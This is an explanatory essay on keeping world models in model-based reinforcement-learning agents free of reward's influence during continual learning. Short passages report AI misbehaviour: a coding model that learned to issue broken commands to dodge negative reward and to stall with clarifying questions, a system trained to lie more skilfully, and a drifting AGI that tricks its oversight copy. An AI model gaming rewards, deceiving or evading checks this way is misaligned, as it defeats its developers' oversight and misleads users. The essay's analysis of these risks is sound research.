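# Keeping a World Model Free of Reward's Influence While an Agent Keeps Learning

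## World models, reward, and learning that does not stop at deployment

A model-based agent chooses its actions using a learned model of its surroundings, called a world model. The world model predicts what the agent will observe next, given what has happened so far and what the agent does. Predictions alone don't determine which action the agent should take, so designers add a reward, a number that scores how things are going at each moment. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent adjusts itself to collect more reward over time.

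Many model-based agents learn to predict and to collect reward at the same time. Designers train others to predict first and collect reward afterwards, hoping to keep reward from influencing the world model. Keeping the two separate is fairly easy in a laboratory, where the designers decide when reward begins. It is harder after deployment, when the agent must keep updating its world model while continually receiving reward.

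### The parts of a model-based agent

A household robot that clears tables and loads the dishwasher gets far more detail from its cameras than it can use. A network called the encoder compresses the images, along with some memory of earlier ones, into a latent state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that represents the current situation. If training has gone well, the list includes information such as the fact that a glass is two centimetres from the edge of the table. The dynamics model takes the latent state and a possible action, such as sliding a plate to the left, and predicts the latent state that would follow.

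The remaining parts deal with reward. Suppose the robot earns a point for every clean glass on the shelf. A small network, the reward head, predicts the points from the latent state. The critic estimates the total future reward from that state, and the actor picks an action. The robot can plan without moving by running its dynamics model several steps ahead and using the reward head and the critic to score each imagined outcome.

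Training adjusts all these networks using losses. A loss is a number that measures how far a network's output fell short, and its gradient gives the direction to change each weight (an adjustable number in the network) to reduce the loss.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out | Typical training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Camera images and other sensor readings | Latent state | Prediction error, shared with the dynamics model |
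| Dynamics model | Latent state and an action | Predicted next latent state | Gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder then produces |
| Reward head | Latent state | Predicted reward | Squared gap between predicted and actual reward |
| Critic | Latent state | Estimate of total future reward | Gap between the estimate and a target built from the next reward |
| Actor | Latent state | An action | Falls as the actor chooses actions with higher estimated reward |

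The critic needs a constructed target because the robot's rewards can't be totalled until the end of its working life, which is too late for training. Training moves V(z), the critic's estimate for latent state z, towards r + γV(z′), where r is the reward just received, z′ is the next latent state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

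An encoder trained only to make the next latent state predictable could turn every image into the same list of numbers, which would make prediction perfect and the model useless. Some designs avoid this by requiring the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) instead describes training the codes to be as informative as possible about their inputs as well as easy to predict from one another. The encoder can then leave out the position of each leaf on a roadside tree but must still represent the cars.

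LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with much the same parts as the robot, except that it minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. Its world model learns by self-supervised learning, predicting some parts of the data from others without reward or human labels. But he assumed that every module would be differentiable, so that the gradient of the cost could pass back through the other modules for planning, reasoning or learning. Another module, the configurator, would prime perception to extract whatever the current task requires. So even when the world model learns from prediction, what the agent values can still influence what it perceives.

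### Predict first, attach reward later

In the two-step recipe, the robot first spends some weeks without reward, watching kitchens, opening doors and pushing objects, while only the encoder and the dynamics model train. There is no reward head yet because there is no reward to predict. The designers then add the reward head, critic and actor and train them on reward, using the latent state from the first stage. LeCun expected most early learning to come from passive observation and a smaller part from interaction, roughly as a baby learns by about nine months that unsupported things fall.

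One reason for the recipe is that an agent's beliefs should not be biased towards what would earn reward. Reward can affect a world model in two ways. In allocation, the model devotes more capacity to what matters for reward, so the robot represents glassware in fine detail and houseplants as a green blur. Distortion is worse, because it makes predictions less accurate by biasing them towards outcomes that earn more reward. Because a tall stack of glasses clears the table faster, for example, the robot predicts that the stack will stand. A planner working from a distorted model would confidently choose bad actions.

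The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes facts from desires. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. The watcher learns what queueing leads to, but gains a reason to queue only if he already likes ice cream. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* makes the same point with MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model. Byrnes writes that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever. Both examples support the claim that prediction cannot supply desires, but they leave open whether existing desires can influence predictions, which is the question that matters for a robot at work.

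Another reason is that designers may want to find a concept inside the model and point to it. Byrnes gives the example of lying. A reward that depends on outward behaviour can only punish a system for getting caught lying, which trains it to lie better. A reward that depended on the system's internal representation of deceiving someone might work better, if designers could locate that representation and it remained stable. Byrnes doubts that this will be easy. He argues that people might come to understand any single entry in a large unlabelled world model, but there would be millions of entries, and a system that kept learning would keep changing them. Pausing the system for each new analysis would give less careful competitors an advantage.

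The last reason is that the world model can be reused for new tasks. Meta AI quotes LeCun on how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, thanks to background knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. Similarly, someone who buys a robot to wash dishes may later want it to keep a toddler away from the stairs. If its world model has learned about stairs and toddlers even though they don't matter for washing dishes, only the reward-related parts of the robot's software have to change.

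All three reasons call for a reward-agnostic world model, meaning one that is not shaped by reward. Reward can influence a world model through gradients or through data. The reward head's loss depends on the latent state, which depends on the encoder's weights, so gradients from that loss change the encoder unless something blocks them. (The Dreamer agents allow this on purpose, using one joint loss.) Reward also determines what the agent does, and therefore what data the world model trains on. A world model is reward-agnostic in the weak sense if reward does not influence it through gradients, and in the strict sense if reward does not influence it through data either.

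Suppose the robot's engineers block every reward gradient. The robot still earns its reward in the kitchen, so it spends its days there and learns a detailed model of the kitchen and a poor one of the bedroom. Its world model is reward-agnostic only in the weak sense. During the reward-free stage, the model is reward-agnostic in both senses without any special mechanism, because there is no reward.

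### Byrnes's case that training does not end

That easy situation would last if the world model could stop learning when the first stage ends. Byrnes thinks a capable agent would need to keep updating its world model. He writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the brain's learning principles: a learned world model, a reward function and lifelong learning. He places it in the same broad category as the household robot, though nobody has invented it yet.

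In the eighth chapter of his series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", last revised in March 2026, Byrnes considers a system that encounters two conflicting expectations: demand curves usually slope down, yet many studies find that a minimum wage causes no unemployment. During training, the system revises its models until it has a subtler understanding that accommodates both, and later learning builds on the result. If a brain-like system encounters the same conflict after deployment, the same algorithm resolves it in the same way, so there is no fundamental line between the two periods. A conventional machine-learning system changes its weights to resolve the conflict during training, but after deployment it can change only its activations, the temporary pattern of activity inside the network.

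Byrnes thinks that working new evidence into existing understanding is more or less the core problem of building AGI. A continual learner has to solve it once, while a system with separate training and deployment has to solve it twice, by different means. He counts this as a huge point in favour of continual learning. The argument is only about plausibility, since engineers do sometimes solve a problem twice when the second solution is easy. Byrnes allows for other designs that are not called continual learning, but expects them to bring essentially the same safety problems if they have similar effects.

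One reader objected that brains also have two solutions, since long-term memory resembles updated weights and short-term memory resembles a language model's context window (the text it can consult while answering). Any future brain-like AGI would presumably have both. Byrnes had written in the chapter that continual learning lets someone call a man Fred a minute after meeting him, and the reader doubted that such a recent memory involves any change to synapses, the brain's nearest equivalent of weights. Byrnes replied that it probably does, although he could be wrong. He said the hippocampus reliably edits synapses after a single experience, while most of the cortex needs several repetitions. The true counterpart of the context window would then be the set of neurons active at a given instant.

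The reader replied by citing the sedative Rohypnol, which blocks the formation of long-term memories but apparently leaves people able to recall a name from a couple of minutes earlier. Byrnes was mildly surprised but kept his view, suggesting that the drug might stop a temporary synaptic change from becoming permanent. The reader is right that the evidence makes the example of Fred a shaky illustration. The larger claim still holds, because even on the reader's account the brain consolidates short-term memories into lasting synaptic changes throughout life. But the objection does suggest that these lasting changes might come in batches, perhaps during sleep, with gaps between them.

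Byrnes holds that this kind of learning is bad for safety and essential for capability. To show what humans are like without it, he points to people with complete anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. To illustrate the danger, he imagines a newly sworn-in president who sincerely wants to resist corruption. The president can give an honest accountant the bank passwords and arrange regular talks with a level-headed friend, but has no airtight way to control his or her own future desires. An AGI that sincerely tries to be helpful today will likewise keep reading, thinking and having experiences, and may or may not still be trying in six months. Byrnes considers letting a saved copy of the earlier system veto some of the later system's choices. He finds the idea reasonable but does not think it solves the problem, because the later system might trick the copy, or might have changed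 for the better and be held back by it.

He adds that the first training run would still cost far more than running the result, because the developer could copy a trained system as often as it liked, with each copy learning the rest on the job. A robot maker could deliver a thousand robots with identical world models, and within months those models would all differ, each shaped by one family's habits and approval. Every week, the maker could infer less about the models from its factory inspection.

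### The contrast with fixed weights

With most language models in public use, by contrast, developers adjust the weights in large steps before release, and a user's praise during a chat session does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Developers can add notes, retrieval and other external memory, but Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that everything that persists is then stored outside the model, which stays frozen. Any effect reward had on such a model's weights therefore came before release.

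How much a system can learn with fixed weights is in dispute. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts any agent that updates persistently during deployment as a continual learner, even if the updates go into a text file. It considers a continual learner effective if it updates constantly, learns efficiently from the updates and keeps its existing abilities. Byrnes reserves "real" continual learning for permanent changes to weights. In *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn*, he proposes training a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because it would have to work out the unfamiliar concepts again at each step of processing, with too few layers to do so. A commenter answered that the model could write explanations suited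 to itself and read them back, so that understanding accumulates in the text. Nobody had run the experiment at the time.

Some models keep changing their weights after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the company Cursor retrains on its users' responses. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) from real use, turns the responses into reward signals, updates all the weights and tests the result before release. It can release a new version every five hours. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool, so the model learned to avoid negative reward by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Composer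 has no separate world model, so these failures of behaviour don't prove that reward distorted its predictions, but they show how quickly a reward signal from live use can shape a network, even with tests before every release.

Many safety methods assume that an agent stops learning once it is deployed. Stephanie Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) argues more generally that much evaluation and alignment work assumes a single static base model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats deployment as another phase of training, whose objective is to do well at the agent's job. Developers can choose the data for earlier phases carefully, but by default nobody chooses the deployment data with alignment in mind, and what the agent learns from it can override safety measures taken before release. The essay compares the agent to people who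 bill by the hour and can become less honest about how they spend their time.

A reward-free training stage keeps reward from influencing the world model by giving the robot no reward in the laboratory. That protection ends when the robot starts work. It then has to learn the layout of a new home, the weight of unfamiliar pans and the habits of the people who live there, all while being rewarded for every clean glass. Keeping reward from influencing these later updates requires some other safeguard.

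## How reward gradients change what a world model represents

To choose a safeguard, designers need to know how reward changes a world model when nothing blocks it. Dreamer, a family of agents developed by the AI researcher Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is a convenient example because it trains its world model on both prediction and reward, and its designers have tested it with each signal removed. The effect depends on how the reward-based loss is defined. A loss for predicting reward accurately can cause allocation, while a loss that falls when the model predicts more reward can cause distortion.

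### The joint loss of a Dreamer agent

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. At each time step t, the encoder turns the image xₜ into a code zₜ, while a memory hₜ carries information forward from earlier codes and actions. The dynamics model updates the memory and predicts the next code from it, before the encoder has processed the next image. From hₜ and zₜ together, a decoder rebuilds the image, the reward head predicts the reward rₜ, and another small head predicts cₜ, which records whether the episode continues. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train all these parts of DreamerV3, the third version, on one loss, averaged over the codes that the encoder produces:

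L = Σₜ ( L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep )

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

Each term in L_pred is small when the model gives a high probability to the image, reward or continuation that occurred. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes, q, is from the dynamics model's prediction, p. The stop-gradient, sg, passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the training signal from flowing back through it. L_dyn uses it to hold q fixed while p moves towards q, and L_rep uses it to hold p fixed while q moves towards p, which makes codes easier to predict. Both terms stop training the networks once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so the encoder has less incentive to discard image content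 to make its codes predictable.

| Loss | What lowers it | Does its gradient reach the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, −ln p(xₜ) | Rebuilding the image accurately | Yes |
| Reward prediction, −ln p(rₜ) | Predicting the received reward accurately | Yes |
| Continuation, −ln p(cₜ) | Predicting correctly whether the episode goes on | Yes |
| L_dyn | Predicting the next code accurately | Only through earlier codes held in memory |
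| L_rep | Producing codes that are easy to predict | Yes, at a tenth of the weight |
| Actor loss | Choosing actions with higher estimated return | No |

The reward term has the same nominal weight as reconstruction, and its gradient reaches the encoder just as directly. The gradient flows from the reward head into zₜ and hₜ, then through the memory into the codes of earlier steps. The only layers it doesn't reach are those that predict a code from hₜ. L_dyn alone trains those layers, so reward affects them only by changing the memory they take as input and the codes they are trained to predict.

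The continuation term can also bring in information about the task. For example, in Dreamer's Minecraft experiments, an episode ends when the player dies, so a model that learns to predict the end also learns something about what reduces reward. Blocking the gradients from the reward head but not from the continuation term would therefore leave a task-related signal in place.

Hafner and colleagues tested the effect of stopping either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks. Value gradients come from the critic, which in DreamerV3 learns partly from replayed experience. The paper presents the results as learning curves, without summary scores, and concludes that performance depends mainly on the reconstruction gradients. An earlier version, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023),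 also reports that reward and value gradients improve performance further on some of the tasks.

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) found that stopping the image gradients made the previous agent, DreamerV2, worse on 51 of 55 Atari games, better on 3 and no different on 1. But the rich signal need not come from pixels. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes Dreamer-CDP, a variant that closes the performance gap seen in earlier attempts to do without image reconstruction.

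These results suggest that designers would often lose little by giving up reward gradients. But *HarmonyDream* reports that increasing the weight on Dreamer's reward loss greatly improved its sample efficiency (how much it learned from a given amount of experience). The paper attributes the default setup's lower efficiency to the observation loss dominating training. In Minecraft, for example, each 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while each reward is a single number. So reward gradients may have mattered little in the ablation partly because Dreamer gives them so little influence, and developers who want faster learning have a reason to give them more.

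### Predicting reward accurately: allocation

A small example shows how the weight on reward determines what a model represents. Suppose the household robot's encoder must summarise a scene in one number. The scene has two independent features: the kitchen's brightness, with variance 9, and the grease on a glass, with variance 1. Reward equals the grease feature, signed so that cleaner glasses score higher. The training loss is the squared error in reconstructing both features, plus w times the squared error in predicting reward.

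If the code keeps brightness, the model's best prediction for grease is its average. The reconstruction error is then 1, the variance of grease, and the reward error is also 1, so the total loss is 1 + w. If the code keeps grease, the model predicts reward perfectly but can only predict the average brightness, so the total loss is 9.

| Weight on reward, w | Loss if the code keeps brightness | Loss if it keeps grease | Better code |
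|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | Brightness |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | Brightness |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | Grease |

The best code switches from brightness to grease when w passes 8, because the loss effectively gives grease a variance of 1 + w, compared with 9 for brightness. A linear blend of the two features would capture a weighted average of these variances, which can't exceed the larger one. A small change in w near 8 can therefore replace all the model's information about brightness with information about grease.

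This is allocation, because the model has lost information about brightness but its predictions haven't become biased towards high-reward outcomes. Without that information, it predicts average brightness. Training doesn't push the reward head to overestimate reward either, since the loss penalises overestimates as well as underestimates. A planner could still make bad decisions if brightness later mattered, for instance because the cameras fail in dim light.

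The scale of the reward also matters. If the robot's owner tripled every reward, the squared reward error would grow ninefold, so a model with w = 1 would behave as if w were 9 and switch to grease. DreamerV3 guards against this problem with a reward loss whose gradients don't grow with the size of the reward. That loss doesn't prevent allocation, because its gradient still reaches the encoder.

Some designers want reward to shape what the model represents. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) pre-train a Dreamer agent with reward so that its latent state captures the task's reward structure. The robot can then use its reward head for guidance where nobody can measure reward. A model pre-trained without reward might lack the information that the reward head needs.

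If the robot's code could hold two numbers, it would keep both features at any value of w, because features compete only when the code is too small to hold them all. A larger latent state reduces the problem, but a real kitchen has far more features than any latent state can hold.

### Raising predicted reward: distortion

Training a world model to predict reward accurately changes how it allocates its capacity. Designers could instead change the model's weights to increase the total reward the agent collects in imagined futures. The model could then lower its loss by predicting futures that are more rewarding than what the agent would actually experience.

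In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) deliberately let reward influence the world model. They point out that designers usually train a model to be accurate but use it to find actions that earn reward, and a more accurate model doesn't always produce better actions. Their method therefore trains the model and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) on the same objective. The model must produce transitions that look realistic and also lead to high reward.

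In their notation, p is the real probability of moving from one state to the next, q is the model's probability, r is a reward that is always positive, and γ is the discount. The agent collects an adjusted reward inside the model:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p / q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The middle term is negative when the model makes a transition more likely than it really is, so it penalises optimism. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the expected discounted sum of r̃ inside the model never exceeds the logarithm of the expected return in the real world. This holds for any model and any policy, so raising the objective raises a guaranteed minimum for the real expected return.

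The model that maximises the objective is not accurate in a world with chance events. If τ is a whole course of events and R(τ) its total discounted reward, the best model assigns it the probability

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / ∫ p(τ′)R(τ′) dτ′

The model multiplies each real probability by the reward that follows and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a tall stack of glasses actually stays standing half the time, and the robot's total reward is 3 if it stands and 1 if it falls. The best model gives the stack a 75% chance of standing, since 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75. Outcomes that are impossible or certain keep their real probabilities, so in theory the distortion affects only uncertain outcomes.

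In practice p is unknown, so the researchers train a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's and use its output to estimate log(p / q). They then train the dynamics model with a loss that falls when the predicted next states have a higher estimated value and when the classifier labels them as real.

The researchers first tried this in a 10 × 10 grid where random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability. In the learned model, the noise pushed the agent towards the goal. The agent solved the task faster than one that learned from a perfect model of the grid, apparently because this optimistic error helped it find the reward. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the model predicted that the puck would move towards the arm before the arm touched it. In a running task, the model made the simulated animal more likely to stay upright after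 tripping.

Neither robotic task had any randomness, so the theory predicts no distortion in them. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that distortion can still arise because a network with limited capacity can't represent the motion exactly. The leftover error looks like randomness, and training biases it towards reward. This matters for any large world model because an environment such as a kitchen is always more complicated than the robot's network, so a loss of this kind could distort the model even where the physics is predictable.

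The penalty in r̃ is meant to keep an agent that uses the optimistic model from overestimating its return. In the example of the stack of glasses, it subtracts about 0.41 from the reward when the imagined stack stands and adds about 0.69 when it falls. But the guarantee requires a perfect classifier, and the penalty also discourages exploration, so in their larger robotic experiments the researchers left it out and trained the policy on ordinary reward inside a model trained to be optimistic.

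The method still roughly matched MBPO, a leading agent with a conventionally trained model, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were more accurate than MBPO's, which were far too high. Even a model trained only for accuracy makes mistakes, and a policy trained inside it can learn to exploit the ones that raise predicted reward. So neither inflated value estimates nor good performance can establish whether reward has distorted a model's weights.

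Standard Dreamer agents avoid this kind of training by giving the networks separate losses. The reward head learns to match the rewards the agent received. The actor learns to raise imagined return while the world model stays fixed. For continuous control, DreamerV2 passes the gradient of the return back through the dynamics model to the actor, but updates only the actor's weights. The protection therefore depends on which weights each loss can update, and a small change to the code would remove it.

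The critic's effect is less clear because its training targets include its own estimates. If those estimates are wrong, its gradient can make the encoder devote capacity to the wrong features. But the critic's loss falls whenever its output gets closer to the target, whether the target is high or low, so the loss doesn't directly favour more optimistic predictions of what happens next.

### What Vakalis's experiments add

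The one-number code shows that reward can change what a model keeps, but real agents have larger codes and several sources of information. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured what a reward signal adds to a latent state that reconstruction and memory are also shaping. The AI researcher Donna Vakalis separates three properties of a piece of information:

- It is reachable if some training signal could identify it. The colour of a mug is visible in every image, while the slipperiness of a floor shows only in how things move.
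- It is admitted if a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity off a network's internal state, can recover it from the finished latent state above a set threshold.
- It is assigned to a route, such as reconstruction or memory, if cutting off that route's information makes the probe fail.

The main testbed was a small world model in the style of DreamerV3. Each 64 × 64 image was determined partly by a few slowly changing hidden numbers and also contained a distractor that varied much more. Vakalis uses the term "task closure" for the numbers needed to answer a given set of questions. A linear probe could recover these numbers from the images with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average. So if they were missing from the latent state, the cause was the training, not the images.

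Reconstruction initially favoured the distractor. Vakalis added a head that had to predict the hidden numbers, but when this head could use the memory h as well as the code z, it relied on h and left z full of the distractor. She therefore restricted the head to z. As she raised the weight on its loss, the R² for recovering the hidden numbers from z rose from 0.547 to 0.877. Raising w in the kitchen example has a similar effect, except that here z had enough room to keep the distractor too. In a version with two hidden numbers, shuffling the targets between training examples reduced the R² to −0.040, so the gain came from the content of the targets.

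She then tested a scalar value signal, a fixed combination of four hidden numbers. The trained code recovered the combination used in the signal with an R² of 0.487, but the four-number closure with an R² of only 0.10. With all four numbers as the target, recovery of the closure rose to 0.765. When the signal was based on the distractor instead, the code recovered the distractor with an R² of 0.874, so the value head itself was working.

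The two main conditions also differed in the form of the head and the way it encoded its target, so the comparison can't isolate the number of targets. Vakalis addressed this by keeping the head fixed and increasing the number of independent targets from one to four. The code admitted one, two, three and then four directions, meaning independent dimensions of the hidden information. Giving a single target more weight still installed only one. She saw the same pattern when the targets went through the value head, averaging over three training runs:

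| Independent value targets | Directions admitted | R² for all four hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

One run with two targets had an extra direction above the threshold for some ways of setting that threshold, so the count holds on average but not in every run. The total loss on the value head also grew with the number of targets, which makes the R² figures hard to compare. The count still looks sound, because putting extra weight on one target did not produce extra directions.

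For the household robot, this suggests that a single reward for clean glasses would pull only a narrow range of information into the latent state, however heavily the designers weighted that reward. Several rewards for different things would pull in more. But Vakalis established the rule for targets that are linear combinations of the hidden numbers. A real reward might depend on them in a more complicated way, so that a single reward pulls several directions into the latent state. She treats how to count such cases as an open problem.

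Reward added nothing where the information was already available. In a control task that showed all four numbers in every image, the model encoded all four whether it trained with reconstruction alone, with a scalar value signal or with the full set of targets. The agent with the scalar signal earned at least 90% as much as the agent with the full set in every paired run. The model also retained a cue shown early in an episode, whatever its training objective, although the trace faded with time. In another environment, a model trained without reward inferred a hidden physical parameter from how things responded to its actions.

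This is encouraging for a reward-free stage, since a reward head may have little left to add to a model that already predicts well. But a model can predict well without learning everything it could from its input. In another environment, a hidden coefficient could be recovered from the statistics of the input with an R² of 0.81, yet a probe found no trace of it in a model trained to predict its next input. Learning the coefficient would have improved the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a head that predicted the coefficient directly, one training run recovered it with an R² of 0.778. Another memorised its training examples until she increased the weight on the new loss tenfold. She describes this experiment as exploratory, but it shows how a model trained only to predict could miss something important for reward if learning it barely improves prediction.

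Vakalis also tested whether training losses can be used to tell which route carries a piece of information. She made a hidden parameter available both directly in each image and, less obviously, in how the system responded over time, then varied which route's removal would raise the training loss more. The image route carried the parameter in every run, even when removing the response route would have raised the loss more. The response route could have carried it, because when she removed the image route during training, the model learned the parameter from the responses with an R² of 0.897. A second experiment, on a different kind of model, also found that the route carrying the information was not always the one whose removal would raise the loss more.

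Chance also affected the results. In a setting where the harder route was just beginning to succeed, 9 of 20 training runs crossed the probe's threshold, although the runs differed only in the random details of training. These tests compared images with responses over time, not reconstruction with reward. Still, they suggest that the size of a reward loss is an unreliable guide to how much a model depends on it, and that one clean training run doesn't guarantee the next.

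These measurements require a controlled setting, because outside it nobody has a list of the numbers that the latent state should contain. The setting also limits the results, since Vakalis used small models and artificial images. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Her main measurements can detect changes in what the latent state contains (allocation), but not errors in how the dynamics model predicts its future (distortion). For example, a model could represent the height of a stack of glasses and still wrongly predict that the stack will stand.

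They also leave open what happens when reward is introduced late. Vakalis hypothesizes that a sufficiently large latent state should contain what the model learns without a task head plus what the head's targets add. She notes that this could fail if attaching the head changes what the model had already learned. A robot that first learns without reward in a laboratory and then receives reward in a kitchen would test this hypothesis.

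## How reward shapes a world model through the experience it collects

Even if its engineers blocked every reward gradient, the household robot would still learn more about the kitchen, where it earns its reward, than about the bedroom. Byrnes holds that predictive learning doesn't fundamentally depend on motivation, since predictions can be checked against what happens. He adds that motivation influences it indirectly, because a person can want to learn about a topic. Someone who loves wine reads about it, and ends up with more accurate beliefs about vineyards than about breweries.

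### The loop from reward to data

As the robot earns points in the kitchen, its critic learns to predict more reward there, and its actor sends it there more often. Kitchen scenes then fill the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agent trains on. The world model also trains on this buffer, so it predicts the kitchen better than the bedroom. As a result, the robot's plans work in the kitchen but often fail in the bedroom, which gives it another reason to stay in the kitchen.

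Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, call such a data stream partly endogenous, meaning that the agent's policy helps determine it. They warn that an agent that explores badly may lack the evidence it needs to adapt later.

The robot spends 990 of its first 1,000 steps in the kitchen and 10 in the bedroom. At each step it pulls a sticky drawer that opens half the time, and it estimates the probability of opening separately for each room from the share of pulls that succeed. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in such an estimate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a probability p and n independent tries.

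| | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 990 | 10 |
| Standard error | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Range within two standard errors of 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.82 |

The bedroom estimate is about ten times less precise than the kitchen estimate, even though no reward gradient enters the calculation. After 100,000 steps with the same split, the bedroom estimate is as precise as the kitchen estimate was at first.

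But more time doesn't help if the model is too small to represent both rooms well. The training loss averages over the buffer, so an error in the kitchen counts 99 times as much as an equal error in the bedroom. A model short of capacity will use it on the kitchen, just as the one-number code switched from brightness to grease when the weight on reward rose. The engineers could offset this allocation through data by giving bedroom samples 99 times as much weight, but the robot would still have only ten tries to learn from.

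### How selective experience makes predictions wrong

Chasing reward can improve a world model's accuracy by giving it more data along the route the agent ends up taking. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks. An "active" agent collected its own data. A "tandem" agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never collected data. Tandem agents often performed worse than active ones. In a maze, the places along the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the stored data, compared with 37 for the tandem agent's route.

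Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction. When the world model wrongly predicts high reward somewhere, the active agent goes there, gets less reward than predicted, and trains on the result. The tandem agent can't do this. Part of the difference remained on some tasks even when the two agents shared a world model, so the tandem agent's policy also contributed.

This correction works mainly on predictions that are too high, because a reward-seeking agent has little reason to visit places where its model wrongly predicts low reward. For example, the robot might give up on the bedroom drawer if it opens three times or fewer in the first ten tries. If the true probability is 0.5, this happens to about 17% of robots, and their low estimates never improve. Another 17% or so see seven or more successes, but they keep using the drawer, and further tries correct their high estimates.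 Averaged over many robots, the estimate ends up below 0.5, even though every recorded outcome was real and the model was trained only for accuracy. This bias is the opposite of distortion, since it makes the model too pessimistic about things the robot has stopped trying.

Data from a skilled agent can also make a model too optimistic. A robot that always grips glasses firmly will record almost only successful lifts. The model can predict these well by learning that lifted glasses reach the shelf, without learning that the grip matters. If a planner then uses the model to evaluate a loose grip, the model predicts success again. The policy's pursuit of reward has therefore distorted the model towards rewarding outcomes, even though no loss favoured optimistic predictions.

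Researchers have seen models ignore actions in this way. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a model trained on expert data from Four Rooms, a simple navigation environment. With 150 trajectories, the model predicted the expert's most likely move whatever action it received. With 300,000 trajectories from the same source, it responded almost perfectly to the action, presumably because the larger dataset contained enough departures from the expert's usual moves. If a robot never grips loosely, more data from its firm lifts won't teach the model what a loose grip does.

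*AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether models can handle new goals when the physics stays the same. A model trained on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, is tested on Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer around the block. The states and actions in Avoid-T are individually familiar from training, but the model fails because it has learned how a pushing agent usually behaves instead of what each action does. This experiment and the Four Rooms one both used data from agents that already pursued goals competently. They show that such data can mislead a model, but not how quickly the problem would develop in an agent learning from reward.

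Hidden information can cause a similar error. Meinert and colleagues cite work by Rezende and colleagues on models that leave out something that influenced both the agent's choices and their outcomes. For example, the robot's policy might use a weight sensor to avoid heavy pans, while its world model sees only the camera images. The model would fit every recorded lift but still be wrong about what happens when a different policy lifts pans regardless of weight.

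One response is to make the agent assign lower values to actions missing from its data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must perform new tasks using data collected for another purpose. In one experiment, he removed every leftward move from a maze dataset. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing actions and failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowered those values reached both. This caution protects the agent's plans from such overestimates but doesn't fill the gaps in its knowledge. If a robot is still collecting data, it could even narrow that data further by discouraging the robot from trying anything unfamiliar.

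### Selection by replay and by developers

Reward can also act on data that the robot has already collected. Some training schemes replay rewarding episodes more often, so that the agent learns good behaviour sooner. If the robot replayed each kitchen step ten times as often as each bedroom step, the bedroom's share of training would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. (Replay also protects against forgetting, which is a separate reason to use it.)

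Chen and colleagues treated the second half of an active agent's buffer, collected after the agent had become more skilled, as expert data. Agents trained only on that half performed worse than agents trained on the whole buffer, and their world models made much larger errors on the states they went on to visit. The less skilled early experience was evidently useful. These models still received reward gradients, however, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

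Developers can let reward influence a world model through their own choices. They might train twenty versions with different learning rates and latent sizes, then keep the one whose robot earns the most reward. Reward then determines which weights go into the product, even though no gradient from reward was used to train any of the versions. Meinert and colleagues raise a related concern about researchers who tune an agent's settings over its whole lifetime, since this uses information that an agent with only one life could not have.

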